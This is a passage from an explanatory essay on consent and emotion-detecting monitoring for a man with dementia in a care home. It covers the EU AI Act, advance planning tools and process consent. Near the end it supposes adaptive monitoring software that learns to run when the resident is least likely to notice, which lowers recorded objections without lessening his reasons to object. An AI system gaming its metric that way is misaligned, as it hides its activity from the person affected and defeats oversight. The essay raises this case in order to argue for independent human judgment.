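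The monitoring can also make ordinary behaviour look like a problem. Berridge and Grigorovich give the example of a system that alerts staff when a resident stays in one spot for longer than usual. Arthur might be sitting by a window because he has discovered that he likes it there. If a worker moves him after every alert, the alerts have led the worker to override a preference that he could still express.

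A home can make refusal more realistic by offering an alternative. If Arthur's family declines the fear sensor, a worker could look in at midnight and three o'clock. If the only alternative is no help at night, the family is choosing under pressure.

### What the EU's AI Act says

Regulators can't know whether Arthur still minds about Daniel, but they can rule out some uses for everyone. Since February 2025, the EU's 2024 AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

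Arthur's care home is also a workplace, so a microphone used to detect fear in his voice will also pick up the worker who comes in to settle him. Estimating his fear allows someone to help him, but giving a manager a stress score for the worker would need a separate medical or safety reason. Wanting staff to sound cheerful would not qualify. The simplest precaution is for the software to discard workers' voices before it estimates anyone's emotions.

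The Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk where it isn't banned. Makers must manage the risks, document the system's accuracy and make human oversight possible. Whoever uses the system must tell the people exposed to it, who in a care home could include staff and visitors as well as residents. These rules cover emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The Act's preamble says that pain and tiredness aren't emotions, so the rules probably don't apply to a pain score like PainChek's, but they do apply to a system that tries to detect fear in someone's voice.

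The 2024 text set August 2026 as the start date for both the high-risk and the disclosure duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, so that date may no longer hold for them. The Act doesn't specify how likely it must be that Arthur is frightened before anyone is told, and it can't make a notice meaningful to someone who forgets it within hours.

### Instructions written in advance

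Arthur's refusal would have been easier to follow if he had recorded his reasons and said what should happen in an emergency. In *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care*, Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2022) present Let's Talk Tech, a web tool they built for this kind of planning. A person with early dementia and a care partner work through four technologies: location tracking, home sensors, web cameras and companion robots. For each, the tool explains the main risks and benefits and suggests alternatives. The person then records whether they would want the technology, refuse it or accept it under certain conditions, and can edit the answers later.

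In the *Let's Talk Tech* pilot (Berridge, 2024), 29 of the 33 enrolled pairs finished, and most found the tool clear and balanced. Care partners afterwards knew more about the person's preferences and felt better prepared to make decisions. The pilot compared the same people before and after, and all but one of the pairs were couples. It can't show whether a tired, worried son would follow the person's instructions five years later.

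Someone also has to find the instructions when they are needed. Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks*, showed a sample report to 32 clinicians, and 30 said they would want such reports for their own patients. Of 15 care partners, however, only ten wanted to share the report with family, and about half with clinicians.

Let's Talk Tech doesn't cover reports of inferred emotions, but a similar document could. Arthur's might have looked like this:

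| What happens at night | First response | Who may know |
|---|---|---|
| He is awake and restless | None | Nobody |
| He is probably frightened | Turn on a lamp, then send a care worker | The care worker |
| He is frightened most nights for two weeks | Arrange a medical check | His doctor |
| He may be injured or seriously ill | Get help immediately | Anyone who can help, including Daniel |

This covers much more than "don't tell Daniel". A care worker can comfort Arthur without breaking a promise, and nobody has to leave him on the floor to protect his privacy. The family would still have to decide what to do if he was terrified and no care worker came, so the document should cover that too.

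### Reading assent from behaviour

An instruction written years ago doesn't show how Arthur feels about the system today. Jan Dewing's process consent, developed for research with people with dementia, offers a way to find out. Hall and colleagues used it because most of the residents they wanted to include couldn't give written consent.

In one study, researchers first asked a consultee, usually a relative, whether the resident would be likely to object to taking part. Minder's researchers also used consultees, but in this study the consultee's agreement only allowed the researcher to approach the resident. The researcher then learned how that person normally showed pleasure, discomfort or refusal, and watched for signs of distress at every meeting. He recorded what happened and discussed it with staff and relatives. A resident could therefore agree one day and refuse the next without saying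 so in words.

This method is easier to apply to a visitor than to a sensor. Arthur can turn away from a researcher who sits down beside him, but if he doesn't react to a radar unit on the wall, he may not know it is there. A care worker would have to show it to him, explain in a sentence that it alerts someone when he's frightened, and watch his reaction. She should do this more than once, and also watch how he responds when the system does something, such as turning on the lamp or speaking.

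Supported decision-making can help while Arthur can still express a preference. A supporter makes the decision simple enough for him to take part, rather than deciding for him. On a calm afternoon, she might show him photographs of Daniel and the night care worker and ask, "If you're scared at night, who should come?" She should ask again on other days and change the order of the photographs, in case he always picks the last one. If he chose at random, he would still give the same answer on all four of four afternoons about one time in eight, so four matching answers are some evidence of a preference but not proof.

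A supporter can also steer him without meaning to. If she smiles when he points to Daniel, he may choose Daniel to please her. She should check his answer against what else he does and cares about. If his choice clearly endangers something he values more, and patient explanation doesn't help, someone with legal authority may have to overrule him, but only on that decision.

### Deciding when to look again

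Arthur's dementia will progress, so any threshold will eventually be wrong for him. Lahr and colleagues recommend regularly reviewing a patient's need for monitoring and the false-alarm rate. For Arthur, a review every three months could cover how often the system raised an alert, what the care worker found, and whether her visit calmed him. It should also include a few nights without the system, if someone can safely check on him in person, to see whether he sleeps better.

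Permission should lapse if nobody carries out the review, by the same reasoning that led the Essex trust to leave Oxevision off unless a patient agrees. If monitoring continues by default, a busy family may never ask whether it still helps. But an automatic shut-off could endanger someone who depends on the alerts, so the home should get a warning well beforehand and arrange night visits if the permission ends.

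### When the system also judges whether he objects

A developer might want to automate process consent by having the system, which already estimates whether Arthur is distressed, also watch for distress at being monitored and switch itself off. But the system would use the same sensors for both, so it would have no independent way to catch its mistakes.

Suppose 100 people like Arthur object to being monitored, and the system recognises the objection in 70 of them. It classifies the other 30 as content and keeps monitoring them. Checking again the next night won't help much, because the still face or quiet voice that caused the first mistake will probably cause another. If a care worker also recognised 70% of objections, and her mistakes were unrelated to the system's, they would both miss only nine people. In practice, some people would be hard for both to read, so the number would be higher,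 but probably well below 30.

The system could also misclassify an objection as a symptom. Minder's staff counted resisting care as a sign of agitation, which is sensible when a carer wants to know how the week has gone. But if Arthur pulls off a wristband because he hates it, a system trained on such labels could record agitation and recommend closer monitoring, and any further objections could strengthen that recommendation.

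Software that adjusts itself to reduce objections could make this worse. It might learn to speak less harshly, which would give Arthur less reason to object. But it might also learn to operate when he is least likely to notice it, which would reduce the number of objections it recorded without giving him any less reason to object.

Someone who doesn't rely on the system's score should therefore judge whether Arthur objects, and some actions should count as a refusal whatever the score. If he unplugs the sensor or hangs a towel over it three nights in a row, the care worker should leave it off, find out what bothers him and check on him herself.
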